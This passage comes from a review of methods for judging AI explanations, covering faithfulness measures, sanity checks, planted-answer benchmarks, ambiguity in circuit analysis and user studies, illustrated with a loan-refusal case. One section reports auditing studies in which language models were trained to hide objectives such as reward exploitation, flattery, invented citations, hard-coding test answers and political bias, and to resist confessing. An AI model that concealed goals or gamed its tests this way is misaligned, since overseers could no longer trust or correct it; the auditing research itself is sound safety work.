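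ROAR may also reward properties of a heatmap that have little to do with accuracy. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent bias connected with blurriness, both in ROAR and in a related measure, ROAD. An experiment in *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* fits this finding. Two methods that produce smooth heatmaps did slightly better on ROAR than the paper's own method, but smoothing that method's heatmaps brought its performance level with theirs.

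### Agreement across a benchmark

Small examples can show that measures disagree, but not how often. Saifullah and colleagues ran 13 explanation methods on four models and eight datasets and scored the results with 17 measures. They class nine as measures of faithfulness, while the other eight concern complexity, stability and axioms that attributions should satisfy. They then calculated Spearman correlations, which compare rankings and run from −1 for opposite orders to +1 for identical ones.

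Several faithfulness measures agreed strongly, including faithfulness correlation, a deletion-style curve, and a version of sufficiency that adds features back in ranked order, which makes it closer to insertion than to DeYoung and colleagues' formula. The rankings from faithfulness correlation were similar whether 20, 40 or 60% of the features were removed, so the reversal in the loan example, with its three features and exact duplicate, may be unusual for long documents.

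Infidelity did not correlate with the other measures. Saifullah and colleagues used a version that adds random noise to the whole input, and it gave nearly the same score to almost every method. Sensitivity-N, which applies the same formula to the removal of random sets of features, had correlations of about 0.5 to 0.65 with the others. *Monotonicity* also failed to correlate. It is 1 if the score rises at every step as features are returned from least to most important, and 0 otherwise. Even one small dip makes it 0, and it was 0 most of the time.

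I would not read the strong correlations as independent confirmation, though. The measures share the same replacement values, so an unfamiliar input can distort several of them in the same way, and one measure in the group is computed directly from another's curves. The benchmark also uses those replacement values to produce the explanations. For instance, its faithfulness estimation correlates each attribution with the fall in score after removing that feature. The feature ablation method defines the attribution as that same fall, so it unsurprisingly does very well on this measure.

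The correlations are also based on how the measures rank methods over many inputs, so two measures can agree that one method is better on average and still disagree about the explanation of a single refusal. Many of the differences between methods were not statistically significant, and Saifullah and colleagues advise caution in ranking one method above another.

### Three choices behind every score

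Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, offer an account of why such scores differ. They rewrite eight published criteria in one form, as a combination of three choices. The *comparisons* are the altered inputs on which one runs the model, the *assessment* says which response counts in the explanation's favour, and the *aggregation* turns the assessments into one number. In symbols,

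faithfulness of *e* = 𝒜[ℓ(ω)], for comparisons ω drawn from ν,

where *e* is the explanation, ν the distribution of comparisons, ℓ the assessment and 𝒜 the aggregation. The measures in this section come out as follows.

| Measure | Comparisons | Assessment | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | only the rationale kept | a small fall in score is good | one comparison |
| Comprehensiveness | the rationale removed | a large fall is good | one comparison |
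| Infidelity | random changes to the input | squared error of the predicted fall | average |
| Faithfulness correlation | random sets of one size removed | actual fall paired with total attribution | correlation |
| Insertion | top-ranked features restored in steps | a high score is good | average over steps |
| Deletion | top-ranked features removed in steps | a low score is good | average over steps |

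ROAR doesn't fit, because it replaces the model as well as the input.

Shanklin and colleagues prove that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can rank explanations in opposite orders. They construct a score that depends on four features, along with three attributions of the same output. They use the two top-ranked features of each attribution as its rationale. To measure infidelity, they remove one feature at a time.

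| Attribution | Top two features | Infidelity (low is better) | Sufficiency (low is better) | Comprehensiveness (high is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each attribution is best on one measure, and any two measures rank at least one pair of attributions in opposite orders. The full score is 20, so dividing every score by 20 turns the scores into probabilities without changing the rankings. The constructed score never falls when a feature is added, so the result doesn't require a strangely behaved model, but it does require interactions between features. The first feature matters most when the other three are present, but keeping only the first two features leaves a score of 1. The proof shows only that reversals can occur, so it is compatible with the strong correlations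 in the document benchmark.

On their account, the measures test different claims, rather than all estimating one quantity with different errors. The same explanation can be read as more than one claim. "Income" may mean that income was enough for the refusal, which is nearly true of the applicant in the table, or that the refusal depended on income, which is false. Sufficiency tests the first claim and comprehensiveness tests the second. Faithfulness only requires that the claim be accurate, so someone has to decide what the claim is before choosing a measure.

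This explains the loan example well. I find it less convincing as a general account of faithfulness, because the shared standard that Shanklin and colleagues find comes partly from their choice of criteria. All eight criteria are based on the model's scores on altered inputs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi instead want an explanation to trace causal steps inside the model. This is a disagreement about what kind of fact an explanation has to match, and no choice of comparisons would settle it. Shanklin and colleagues recognise that such disputes are possible and limit their conclusion to attributions and rationales for prediction models.

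### Credit-refusal notices

If the claim depends on use, that use may justify choosing one measure over another. Shanklin and colleagues test this on the notices that US lenders must send when they refuse credit. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require a notice to state the "principal reasons" for the refusal. Under the official interpretation, the reasons must accurately describe factors the lender actually considered or scored, and the notice may not omit a principal reason. The interpretation doesn't prescribe a method for selecting the reasons or require the lender to explain how a factor counted. The notices are meant to discourage discrimination and to help applicants improve their applications or correct errors.

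Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo have proposed a method for producing such notices. The method groups related features into factors, such as several measures of credit history, and compares the applicant with an approved reference profile. Each factor's Shapley value is its share of the difference in score, and the notice names the factors with the largest values. Shanklin and colleagues prove that, for notices of a fixed length, the method gives the same ranking as a weighted form of faithfulness correlation, so we can examine its choices like those of any other measure.

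The setting helps most with choosing the reference profile. The notice explains why the lender refused the application instead of approving it, a contrast of the kind Miller describes, and one of the regulation's example methods compares the applicant with people at or slightly above the passing score. Applicants who want to qualify also need to know how they fell short of the threshold. These considerations all favour a reference near the threshold. The Wells Fargo procedure permits one, but its published illustration uses a profile at a favourable 75th percentile on every feature, which can give prominence to shortcomings that hardly mattered for approval.

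The regulation also seems to rule out removing features by condition, though Shanklin and colleagues don't draw this conclusion. That method can give credit to a feature the model never uses. A notice that named such a feature would give a reason the lender hadn't scored, which the official interpretation forbids. Replacing values avoids this, since replacing a feature the model ignores cannot change the score, but it brings back the problem of unfamiliar inputs.

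The setting is less helpful when factors interact. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit add 4 to the model's score for default risk, but only together. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, each on its own. Shapley values split the 4 into 2 and 2, so a notice with two reasons names missed payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either of the interacting factors would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either factor in the notice. If the record of existing credit was wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

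The alternative of ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone fails in the opposite case, where either of two adverse factors is enough for the penalty. Income and turnover are such a pair. Correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so neither gets any credit. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the purposes of the notice count against the Shapley ranking in some cases but do not provide a rule to replace it.

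Grouping the features can resolve the disagreement in the loan example. If we treat income and turnover as one factor, "money", the scores in the table give it a sufficiency of 0.1 and a comprehensiveness of 0.6, against 0.6 and 0.1 for credit history. Its Shapley value is 0.65 against 0.15, and insertion and deletion both score better with money first. Replacing income and turnover together also avoids creating an applicant with a good income and almost no turnover. Yeh and colleagues similarly remove square patches from images, because removing scattered pixels loses little when the neighbouring pixels carry much the same information.

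Shanklin and colleagues take the grouping as given, but a lender still has to choose it. A notice has to be readable, which favours broad factors, but a factor as broad as "money" doesn't tell an applicant which entry to check for a mistake. A lender could also group an embarrassing factor with a harmless one and name the group after the harmless one, which would defeat the purpose of discouraging discrimination. Grouping also wouldn't help with credit history and heavy borrowing, because they interact without duplicating each other. Shanklin and colleagues leave justifying the assessment and the aggregation to later work, and compare only notices with the same number of reasons.

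When an analyst writes "mainly because the credit history is short", no regulation defines "mainly because". The analyst could state the claim as "with a longer history and everything else unchanged, the model would have approved this application", and test it by running the model. If the analyst means that a short history would have been enough for a refusal whatever the applicant earned, the analyst could test that by keeping the history fixed and varying income and turnover together.

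## Can tests with a known answer show which explanations to trust?

Comparing an explanation with the correct one would be simpler than testing it by altering applications, but a trained model doesn't normally come with a correct explanation. A training procedure, rather than a person, built the lender's trees by choosing thresholds that fitted past repayments. The lender can print every threshold, but the printout doesn't show how much this applicant's income counted.

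Knowing more about borrowers wouldn't show which features the model uses either. Even if an economist proved that income affects repayment and account turnover doesn't, the model might still use turnover. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) distinguishes the features that determine the outcome in the data from those that influence the model's output. An explanation of the model should match the features that influence its output, even where the model relies on a spurious correlation. But finding them in ordinary data means removing features, which creates the same unfamiliar inputs that cause problems for the faithfulness measures.

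Researchers have therefore built cases where they know at least part of the answer in advance.

### Scrambling the model

At a minimum, we know that an explanation should change when the model does. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested this on heatmaps for image networks. They replaced a trained network's weights with random values, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the heatmap at each stage with the original. In a second test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained the same kind of network until it had memorised over 95% of the labels. This network does no better than chance on new images, so it has learned nothing general about what the images show. If a method produces much the same heatmap for a normally trained network as for one with random weights or shuffled labels, the heatmap doesn't depend on what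 the network learned. An edge detector is the extreme case, because it outlines the objects in an image without using any model, yet its output looks a lot like a heatmap.

Maps of the network's gradient, which measures how the output responds to tiny changes in each pixel, changed as they should. So did maps from GradCAM, a method that works from the last convolutional layer. Maps from Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that sets negative values to zero on the way back through the network, hardly changed. With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird stayed visible after several blocks of layers had lost their trained weights, but the signs of the values changed so much that their rank correlation with the original map fell to about zero. Adebayo and colleagues warn that an analyst who judged such maps only by eye could mistake one from a ruined network for a legitimate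 one.

The lender could run the second test by shuffling the repayment outcomes among past applicants and fitting new trees. If the tool still gives "short credit history" as the reason for nearly every refusal, it probably isn't describing the model. Passing the test proves much less, because a tool that drew bars of random length would also pass.

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) shows that this weakness affects real methods. It proves that, under mild conditions, a common measure of image similarity has its lowest expected value when the two heatmaps are uncorrelated. Pure noise therefore scores very well, and gradients in many networks resemble noise. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) suggests that scrambling may also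 make the network's function less smooth and its gradients noisier. If so, part of the change in a gradient map comes from the added noise.

Failures are open to doubt as well. When only the upper layers are randomized, the lower ones still filter the image, and if they don't respond to a patch of grass, nothing above them can. A faithful heatmap should therefore leave the grass blank both before and after randomization. Some networks also have connections that carry signals around the randomized layers. In one such network, ResNet-34, Binder and colleagues found that the outputs for the 1,000 classes still correlated with the original outputs, so a faithful explanation shouldn't have changed completely. In their faithfulness test, which covers parts of the image with a blurred copy, Guided Backpropagation clearly beat the gradient methods that do better under randomization.

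In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) attribute some of the failures to the choice of images. In a standard set of handwritten digits, each picture contains only the digit, so a trained and an untrained network may both respond to it, and similar heatmaps would then be correct. Yona and Greenfeld built tasks where the heatmaps should differ. In one, each picture paired an object that determined the label, such as an espresso, with one that didn't, such as a baboon. In their examples, with both plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation, the heatmaps for the trained network highlighted the espresso, while those for networks without this training covered both objects. The evidence is mostly example heatmaps, but it is enough to show that Guided Backpropagation's heatmaps can change with the model. They conclude that requiring heatmaps to change with the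 model may be too weak a test to separate the existing methods.

Randomised models seem more useful for checking a single finding than for ranking methods. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a study in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. The usual analysis of the time, which didn't correct for the large number of comparisons, found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the photographs. The paper reports a similar result for a language network with random weights. Using the network's internal values for 300 sentences from film reviews, a simple classifier could partly predict whether each sentence was positive. The paper recommends repeating an analysis on randomised networks and checking whether the finding from the trained network stands out from those results.

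Suppose credit history makes up 60% of the total bar length in the lender's tool. The analyst fits 20 models to shuffled outcomes, and credit history reaches 60% or more in 5 of them. The chance of a share at least this large when there is nothing to find is then about (5 + 1) / (20 + 1) = 0.29, so the long bar is weak evidence of anything the model learned. If none of the 20 reached 60%, the figure would be 1/21, just under 0.05. The analyst could then say that the procedure doesn't routinely give credit history such a long bar when there is nothing to find, though money could still have been the larger obstacle.

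### Planting the reasons

To find out whether an explanation gives the right reason, one needs a model whose reasons are known in more detail. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues start from FunnyBirds, an earlier set of artificial bird pictures. Each bird has six parts, such as a beak and wings, and the combination of parts determines its class. The training pictures include birds with parts missing, so a bird without wings isn't strange to the network. The correct importance of part *j* is the fall in the model's output when that part disappears:

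*g*<sub>j</sub> = *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* without part *j*)

Because this answer comes from the model's own outputs, it holds even if the model has learned the wrong rule for a class.

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues extend the idea to three other kinds of data. They turn the birds into black-and-white silhouettes, and then turn each silhouette into a time series by following its outline and recording the distance from the centre. They also build a table with three features, each between 0 and 1 in steps of 0.01. A row of the table is positive when

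0.5 sin(π*x*<sub>1</sub>/2) + 0.25 sin(π*x*<sub>2</sub>/2) + 0.125 sin(π*x*<sub>3</sub>/2) > 0.6,

and the correct importance of a feature is the fall in the trained model's output when the feature drops by one step. They tested nine explanation methods, though not every method on every kind of data. *Similarity* is the overlap between the explanation and the correct answer, with 1 for a perfect match. The *AUC* measures how well an explanation separates important places from unimportant ones, with 0.5 for chance.

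| Method | Silhouettes, similarity | Silhouettes, AUC | Time series, similarity | Table, similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.378 | 0.500 | not tested | 0.980 |
| LIME | 0.293 | 0.932 | 0.442 | 0.560 |
| KernelSHAP (a version of SHAP) | 0.342 | 0.848 | 0.007 | 0.601 |
| RISE (random masking) | 0.343 | 0.573 | 0.522 | not tested |

No method did well throughout. On silhouettes, LIME has the lowest similarity but the highest AUC. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues explain that LIME and KernelSHAP first divide the picture into segments, which keeps them from highlighting the background, but then spread the credit wrongly among the bird's parts. So even with the correct answer, one must decide what counts as close to it. The differences in similarity between methods on silhouettes are also small compared with the variation between pictures.

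The gradient's near-perfect score on the table is unsurprising, because the fall in output over one tiny step is almost the same as the slope, which is what the gradient measures. Methods that compare the input with zero measure something different. Take a row with the values 1, 0.5 and 0.5, and suppose the model's output rises and falls with the sum in the formula. Lowering each feature by one step reduces the sum by about 0.00006, 0.0028 and 0.0014. The first feature ranks last because the sine curve is almost flat at its top. Lowering each feature to zero instead reduces the sum by 0.5, 0.18 and 0.09, so the first feature ranks first. KernelSHAP replaces missing features with zero in this experiment, so it would be correct to rank that feature first, but doing so would lower its score.

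The benchmark removes one part at a time, so near-duplicates such as income and turnover would both get a "correct" importance near zero. A benchmark provides the correct answer to one question about the model, so an explanation that answers a different question can fail the test without being wrong.

Success on built cases is therefore a doubtful predictor of success on ordinary models. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues regard such benchmarks as a complement to evaluation in real applications. Their own scores don't carry over well from one kind of built data to another. The gradient's score falls from 0.980 on the table to 0.378 on silhouettes, and KernelSHAP's falls to almost nothing on time series, perhaps because KernelSHAP treats every time step as independent. The built table also contains every combination of its three features, unlike the lender's records.

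The lender could narrow the gap by keeping its real applicants' features, replacing their repayment outcomes with ones generated by a simple rule based on income, and training a new model on the result. The new model might learn the rule partly through turnover, so the analyst would still have to check its behaviour before scoring any explanation. Good results would show that a method can handle near-duplicate features, at least when the rule is simple. The lender would learn more from a failure, because if a method is meant to answer the question the benchmark tests and still can't recover a simple reason, the lender has little reason to trust it on a model with more complicated ones.

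### Hiding a behaviour for investigators to find

An explanation can be accurate while the analyst's interpretation of it is wrong, as happened with the note about credit history. Auditing experiments test whether the analyst's conclusion is correct. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a language model to exploit flaws in how its training rewarded it and to conceal this objective. Four teams who didn't know the objective then investigated the model with auditing tools, and three found it.

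People can't repeat such an exercise once they know the answer, and one model is a narrow basis for comparing tools. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) replaces the teams with a language-model agent and the single model with 56. Each model has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing citations about AI safety, or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Each model learned its behaviour from either example conversations or invented documents that described it, and was then trained in one of two ways not to confess, which makes 56 combinations.

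The agent, a version of Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model under investigation, and in most conditions it had one other tool. After a fixed amount of work, it gave ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if another language model judged any of the ten to be right. Sheshadri and colleagues repeated this 16 times for each combination of model and tools.

With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool had the model continue plain text outside the chat format, which may bring out information it doesn't give as an assistant. Success rose to 58.0% when another language model wrote a varied set of opening texts for this tool, but without them the tool didn't help. Tools that examine the network's internals raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing.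 On models with the stronger training, these tools did slightly worse than chat alone.

How the behaviour got into the model affected the agent's success about as much as which tools the agent had. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. In the hardest group, nine of the twelve extra tools lowered its success rate compared with chat alone, and none raised it by more than 2.1 percentage points. A benchmark built only from the easiest group would have made several tools look much more dependable than they are.

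Some of the failures came after a tool had found the right evidence. One model wrote code that hard-coded the expected answers to a problem's tests. A tool that breaks down the network's internal values found features related to the format of programming problems, but the agent then asked general questions about coding and missed the behaviour. Another model grew more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. The agent read summaries that described this directly, but mistook it for flattery. An explanation can be accurate and relevant and still not lead the investigator to the right interpretation. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that this gap may narrow with more capable agents.

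Success in such an experiment shows that a particular investigator with particular tools can find the kind of behaviour that was planted. Faults that arise in normal training may be harder to find. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow training changes a small and readable part of a network, while these faults may be more spread out. Their main results also come from one underlying model, Llama 3.3 70B. The scoring is generous too, since an investigator can succeed with one right guess and nine wrong ones, while the lender's analyst writes a single note.

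Unlike the other tests, these experiments help show how much it means when an investigator finds nothing. Suppose a lender thinks there is a 10% chance that its model contains a hidden rule, and its analysts, who never raise false alarms, look for one and find none. If they find half of the rules that the lender plants in practice models, the chance falls to about 5%. If they find only a fifth, it falls to about 8%. Both figures assume that real rules are as easy to find as planted ones. Real rules are probably harder to find, so the true reduction is probably smaller.

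### Several accounts that pass the same tests

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain which algorithm a network carries out and where in the network it does so. They usually find one explanation that passes their tests and report it. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) searched for every explanation that passes, in a network small enough to allow it. The network has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes "exclusive or", outputting 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

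They first looked for *circuits*, parts of the network that still compute the right answer with everything else deleted, and found 85. They then tried to read each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, and found an average of 535.8 consistent readings per circuit. One neuron can have two readings. For example, a neuron that adds two inputs, each 0 or 1, takes the values 0, 1 and 2. It reads as OR if "on" means above 0.5, and as AND if "on" means above 1.5.

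The other approach starts with an algorithm and looks for it in the network. One candidate computes *P* = (*A* or *B*) and *Q* = (*A* and *B*), then outputs 1 if *P* is true and *Q* is false. To test whether certain neurons represent *Q*, researchers run the network on inputs 1 and 0 but give those neurons the values they take on inputs 1 and 1. If they do represent *Q*, the output should change from 1 to 0. The account passes if the network's output matches the algorithm's for every such exchange. Méloux and colleagues tried only two algorithms and found 159 ways of placing them in the network that passed, including at least one for each algorithm. Together with the readings of the circuits, this makes over 45,000 accounts of one tiny network, most of which are incompatible with one another.

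As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit-based explanations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on up to four tasks at once reduced the number, presumably because it had less spare capacity. These are toy networks, and Méloux and colleagues accept that large models may behave differently, but they think anyone who expects the problem to disappear should show why. In a bigger network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone.

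### Is there one correct interpretation?

Part of the conflict arises because researchers claim more than the test supports. If a circuit works on its own, its neurons are sufficient, but other circuits can be sufficient too, just as a low income and a low turnover can each be nearly enough for a refusal. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this *overdetermination* and distinguishes it from *underspecification*, where there is too little evidence to tell rival explanations apart. Two researchers who each report a sufficient circuit can both be right. They contradict each other only if each claims that the network works only by their own circuit.

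Stricter criteria, such as requiring an account to cover all of the network's internal states or to justify leaving components out, would remove some of the remaining accounts. Preferring the simplest account is a more familiar approach, but it didn't single one out in Méloux and colleagues' experiments, and they ask whether one extra neuron is a good reason to reject a completely different explanation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a case where the two simplest explanations are mirror images, so a preference that treats mirror images alike couldn't choose between them.

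The paper proposes to treat an explanation as a small model that answers questions about the large one. Let *q* be a question, such as what the score would be after a certain change, and let μ say how often each question comes up. An explanation *e* then has the average error

*L*(*e*) = E<sub>*q*~μ</sub>[*D*(the model's answer to *q*, the answer *e* gives to *q*)],

where *D* measures the distance between the answers. Someone has to choose the questions, the allowed forms of explanation and the measure of distance. After that, it is a matter of fact which explanations have the lowest error. If several tie, the paper recommends reporting all of them instead of picking one. Asking fewer questions can't break a tie between explanations that answer everything correctly, but asking more may.

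Someone can still believe that a network really carries out one algorithm, but they need evidence that rules out the others. On a pragmatic view, which Méloux and colleagues also discuss, several incompatible accounts are acceptable as long as each predicts what the model will do and helps people control it. That seems right until the accounts imply different actions.

"The model relies on income" and "the model relies on turnover" fit the lender's past decisions almost equally well. But the refused applicant can raise turnover without earning more, by moving the same savings in and out of a bank account every month. This should help the applicant get the loan only if the model relies on turnover. The analyst can test which explanation is right by running the model on the application with a higher turnover and the same income. Such an application would be unusual, but this applicant might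 actually submit it. If nobody is going to act on the difference, the analyst can leave the question open and record what the two explanations have in common, which is that the applicant had too little money.

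## What have experiments with people shown about the quality of explanations?

An explanation can match the model exactly and still mislead a loan officer who reads it, or have no effect on the officer's decision. Researchers therefore run user studies, in which they give people explanations and record what happens. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025) reviews 100 articles on such studies. The measures it describes include questionnaires about satisfaction and trust, interviews, completion times and accuracy.

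Four protocols matter most for judging an explanation. This is how they might look if the lender ran them with its loan officers.

| Protocol | What the officers do | Result that counts against the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction rating | rate how clear, helpful or trustworthy it is | they rate the tool no higher with it than without it |
| Forward simulation | predict the model's decision on an application | they predict no better than officers who lack the explanation |
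| Fault finding | examine a model with a planted fault and say whether to use it | they recommend the faulty model as readily as a sound one |
| Joint decision | decide on the loan themselves, with the model's advice | they decide no better than officers who see only the advice |

Every protocol needs a comparison group. If the model refuses 70% of the applications in a simulation test, an officer who always guesses "refused" scores 70% without understanding the model. If officers predict the model poorly, the explanation may be unfaithful, or it may be accurate but too hard to use.

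### Predicting a model and correcting it

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people work better with a model whose workings they can see. Across four experiments, 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Some participants had a model with two features (bathrooms and floor area), and others had one with eight. Some saw the weights, while others saw only the predicted price. The two models gave the same rounded predictions for all but one unusual apartment, so differences in behaviour came from how the model was presented.

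In the first experiment, 1,250 participants were divided among these four versions and a group with no model. Those with a model guessed its prediction, saw the prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price. If *m* is the model's prediction, *u*<sub>m</sub> the guess at that prediction and *u*<sub>a</sub> the participant's own estimate, then

- simulation error = |*m* − *u*<sub>m</sub>|;
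- deviation = |*m* − *u*<sub>a</sub>|.

Participants who saw the weights of the two-feature model had the lowest simulation error. However, they did not follow the model's predictions any more closely than participants who used the eight-feature model without seeing its weights. Following the predictions more closely would have helped them, because the model was more accurate on ordinary apartments than they were.

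The last apartment was invented and had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the odd layout, so its prediction was much too high. The weights were a faithful explanation because they were the model itself, yet participants who could see them corrected this mistake less than participants who couldn't. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave the same results.

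Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think showing the weights did harm because it gave people too much to look at, and their later experiments offer some support. In the third, about 1,000 participants estimated every price before seeing the model, then revised their estimates. The researchers could then calculate the *weight of advice*, which is how far a person moves from their first estimate divided by the distance from that estimate to the model's prediction. Someone who first says $900,000, sees a prediction of $1,100,000 and settles on $1,000,000 has a weight of advice of 0.5. The weight of advice hardly differed between the simplest transparent model and the eight-feature black box. But participants who saw the model's weights corrected its mistakes better than those in the earlier experiments, perhaps because they had already noticed the odd layouts. In the fourth experiment, some participants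 saw a note pointing out that an apartment was unusual, and for them the harm from showing the weights almost disappeared.

The participants were laypeople who saw a whole model, so the result may not apply to a loan officer who sees three bars explaining a single decision. It does suggest that if the database records missing credit histories as zero years, a simple warning beside the zero may help the officer more than further detail about the model.

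### A simplified task and the real one

Forward simulation is a proxy task, which researchers use because it is easier to run than people's real work with the model. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested whether proxy tasks give the same results as the real work. Participants saw 24 photographs of meals, each with the question of whether fat made up more than a certain percentage of the nutrients. A simulated AI answered correctly for 75% of the meals. It explained its answers either with *examples*, four photographs of meals it classed as similar, or with *ingredients*, a list of what it had recognised on the plate.

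In the proxy task, 183 people predicted the AI's answer. In the real task, 102 other people themselves answered the question about fat. Of these, 65 saw the AI's recommendations with each kind of explanation in turn, 19 saw the recommendations without explanations, and 18 had no AI.

| | Examples | Ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy task: trust in the AI, from 1 to 5 | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Proxy task: correct predictions of the AI | 64% | 64% |
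| Real task: trust in the AI, from 1 to 5 | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Real task: correct answers when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Real task: correct answers when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

In the proxy task, people trusted the examples more and said they preferred them, but in the real task they favored the ingredients on both counts. There was no difference between the two explanations in forward simulation, but there was a large one in the real task when the AI was wrong. People in the real task also caught fewer errors with the explanations they preferred. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

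Explanations helped overall. Participants answered 46% of the questions correctly without the AI, 68% with its recommendations alone, and 74% with both recommendations and explanations, although the groups without explanations were small. But participants would have scored 75% by copying the AI every time.

Overall accuracy also hides most of the difference between the two explanations. When the AI is right on three quarters of the meals, the figures in the table average out to about 74% for examples and 73% for ingredients. If the AI had been right 95% of the time and people had behaved the same way, accuracy would have been slightly higher with ingredients, at 79% compared with 77% for examples. A lender with a fairly accurate model could therefore choose the explanation that is worse at helping people catch mistakes, unless it measures accuracy separately for right and wrong recommendations.

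Buçinca and colleagues then asked 11 people to do the real task while saying their thoughts aloud, a standard way to study how people use an interface. Eight of them preferred the examples, as people had in the proxy task. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that talking changed the result by making participants think harder about the explanations.

### Better decisions together

Several studies had reported that people decide better when an AI explains its advice. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) compared the results of these studies with what the AI achieved alone. Four of the comparisons follow, including one each from the studies of apartments and meals.

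| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 51.1% correct | 87.0% | 74.6% |
| Predicting a person's income category | 65% correct | 75% | 73% |
| Judging the fat in meals | 46% correct | 75% | 74% |
| Estimating apartment prices | average error $331,000 | $200,000 | $232,000 |

In each case the AI would have done better without the person. An explanation could raise accuracy in such a study just by making people follow the AI more often, so an improvement is weak evidence that they understood anything.

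Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks that people and the AI did about equally well. Their 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from a law-school admission test. The comparison group saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Other groups also saw an explanation, either highlighted words or phrases in the review or a short written argument for the logic question. On beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. Together they reached 89% when people saw only the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when LIME also highlighted the words behind the answer. Adding an explanation did not significantly improve accuracy in any of the three tasks, even when a person had written or selected the explanation.

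The average combines two opposite effects. On beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On book reviews, however, people were 5% more accurate on the AI's mistakes when they saw explanations than when they saw the confidence figure alone. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of those mistakes were easy to see, so participants learned to rely on the AI less.

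They also tried an adaptive explanation, which added the case for the second most likely answer whenever the AI's confidence was low. People then agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their final accuracy did not rise significantly. Even so, 70% of participants in the beer task who saw adaptive explanations prepared by a person called the AI's assistance useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence.

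Of these tasks, the logic questions most resemble the use of language models, because one of the researchers wrote a supporting argument for each option, including the wrong ones. Users are in much the same position when a language model defends a wrong answer. *Knowing What You Cannot Explain* (Stradiotti, Teso and colleagues, 2025) warns that explanations can persuade people to accept wrong predictions, and cites three studies. One of them is about using language models to check facts, and according to its title they help "except when they are convincingly wrong".

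A more recent experiment is closer to the lender's situation. Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, collected 3,735 case reviews from 37 participants, some of them professional fraud analysts. The cases came from five datasets, including credit applications and real financial transactions. Participants saw the model's score and, except in the control condition, a bar chart of Shapley values with short written reasons, then marked the case as risky or not. The study used eight versions of the Shapley values, which differed in what replaced a missing feature.

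None of the eight methods reliably improved accuracy. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues report odds ratios, where 1 means the same odds as without an explanation. The ratios for accuracy ranged from 0.76 to 1.19, and none differed significantly from 1. The ratios for confidence ranged from 1.02 to 1.58. Removing features by condition, the method behind the bar chart that misled the lender's analyst, had the highest ratio for confidence but a ratio of 0.99 for accuracy.

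With 37 participants, the estimates for accuracy are imprecise. If people judged 80% of the cases correctly without explanations, the uncertainty around the 0.99 estimate means that their accuracy with explanations could be anywhere from about 73% to 85%. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues see a severe risk of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice too readily. Higher confidence without higher accuracy is a reason to worry about this bias, but it doesn't show that analysts accepted more of the model's mistakes.

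They also checked whether the numerical measures predicted how people responded. None of the usual measures was associated with greater clarity or confidence, and explanations that concentrated on a few features were associated with lower confidence. The version of Shapley values that scored best on insertion and concentration was among those people found confusing. The lender therefore can't use an insertion score to predict whether its officers will find an explanation clear, though this doesn't discredit insertion as a measure of faithfulness.

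### Finding a fault that nobody has mentioned
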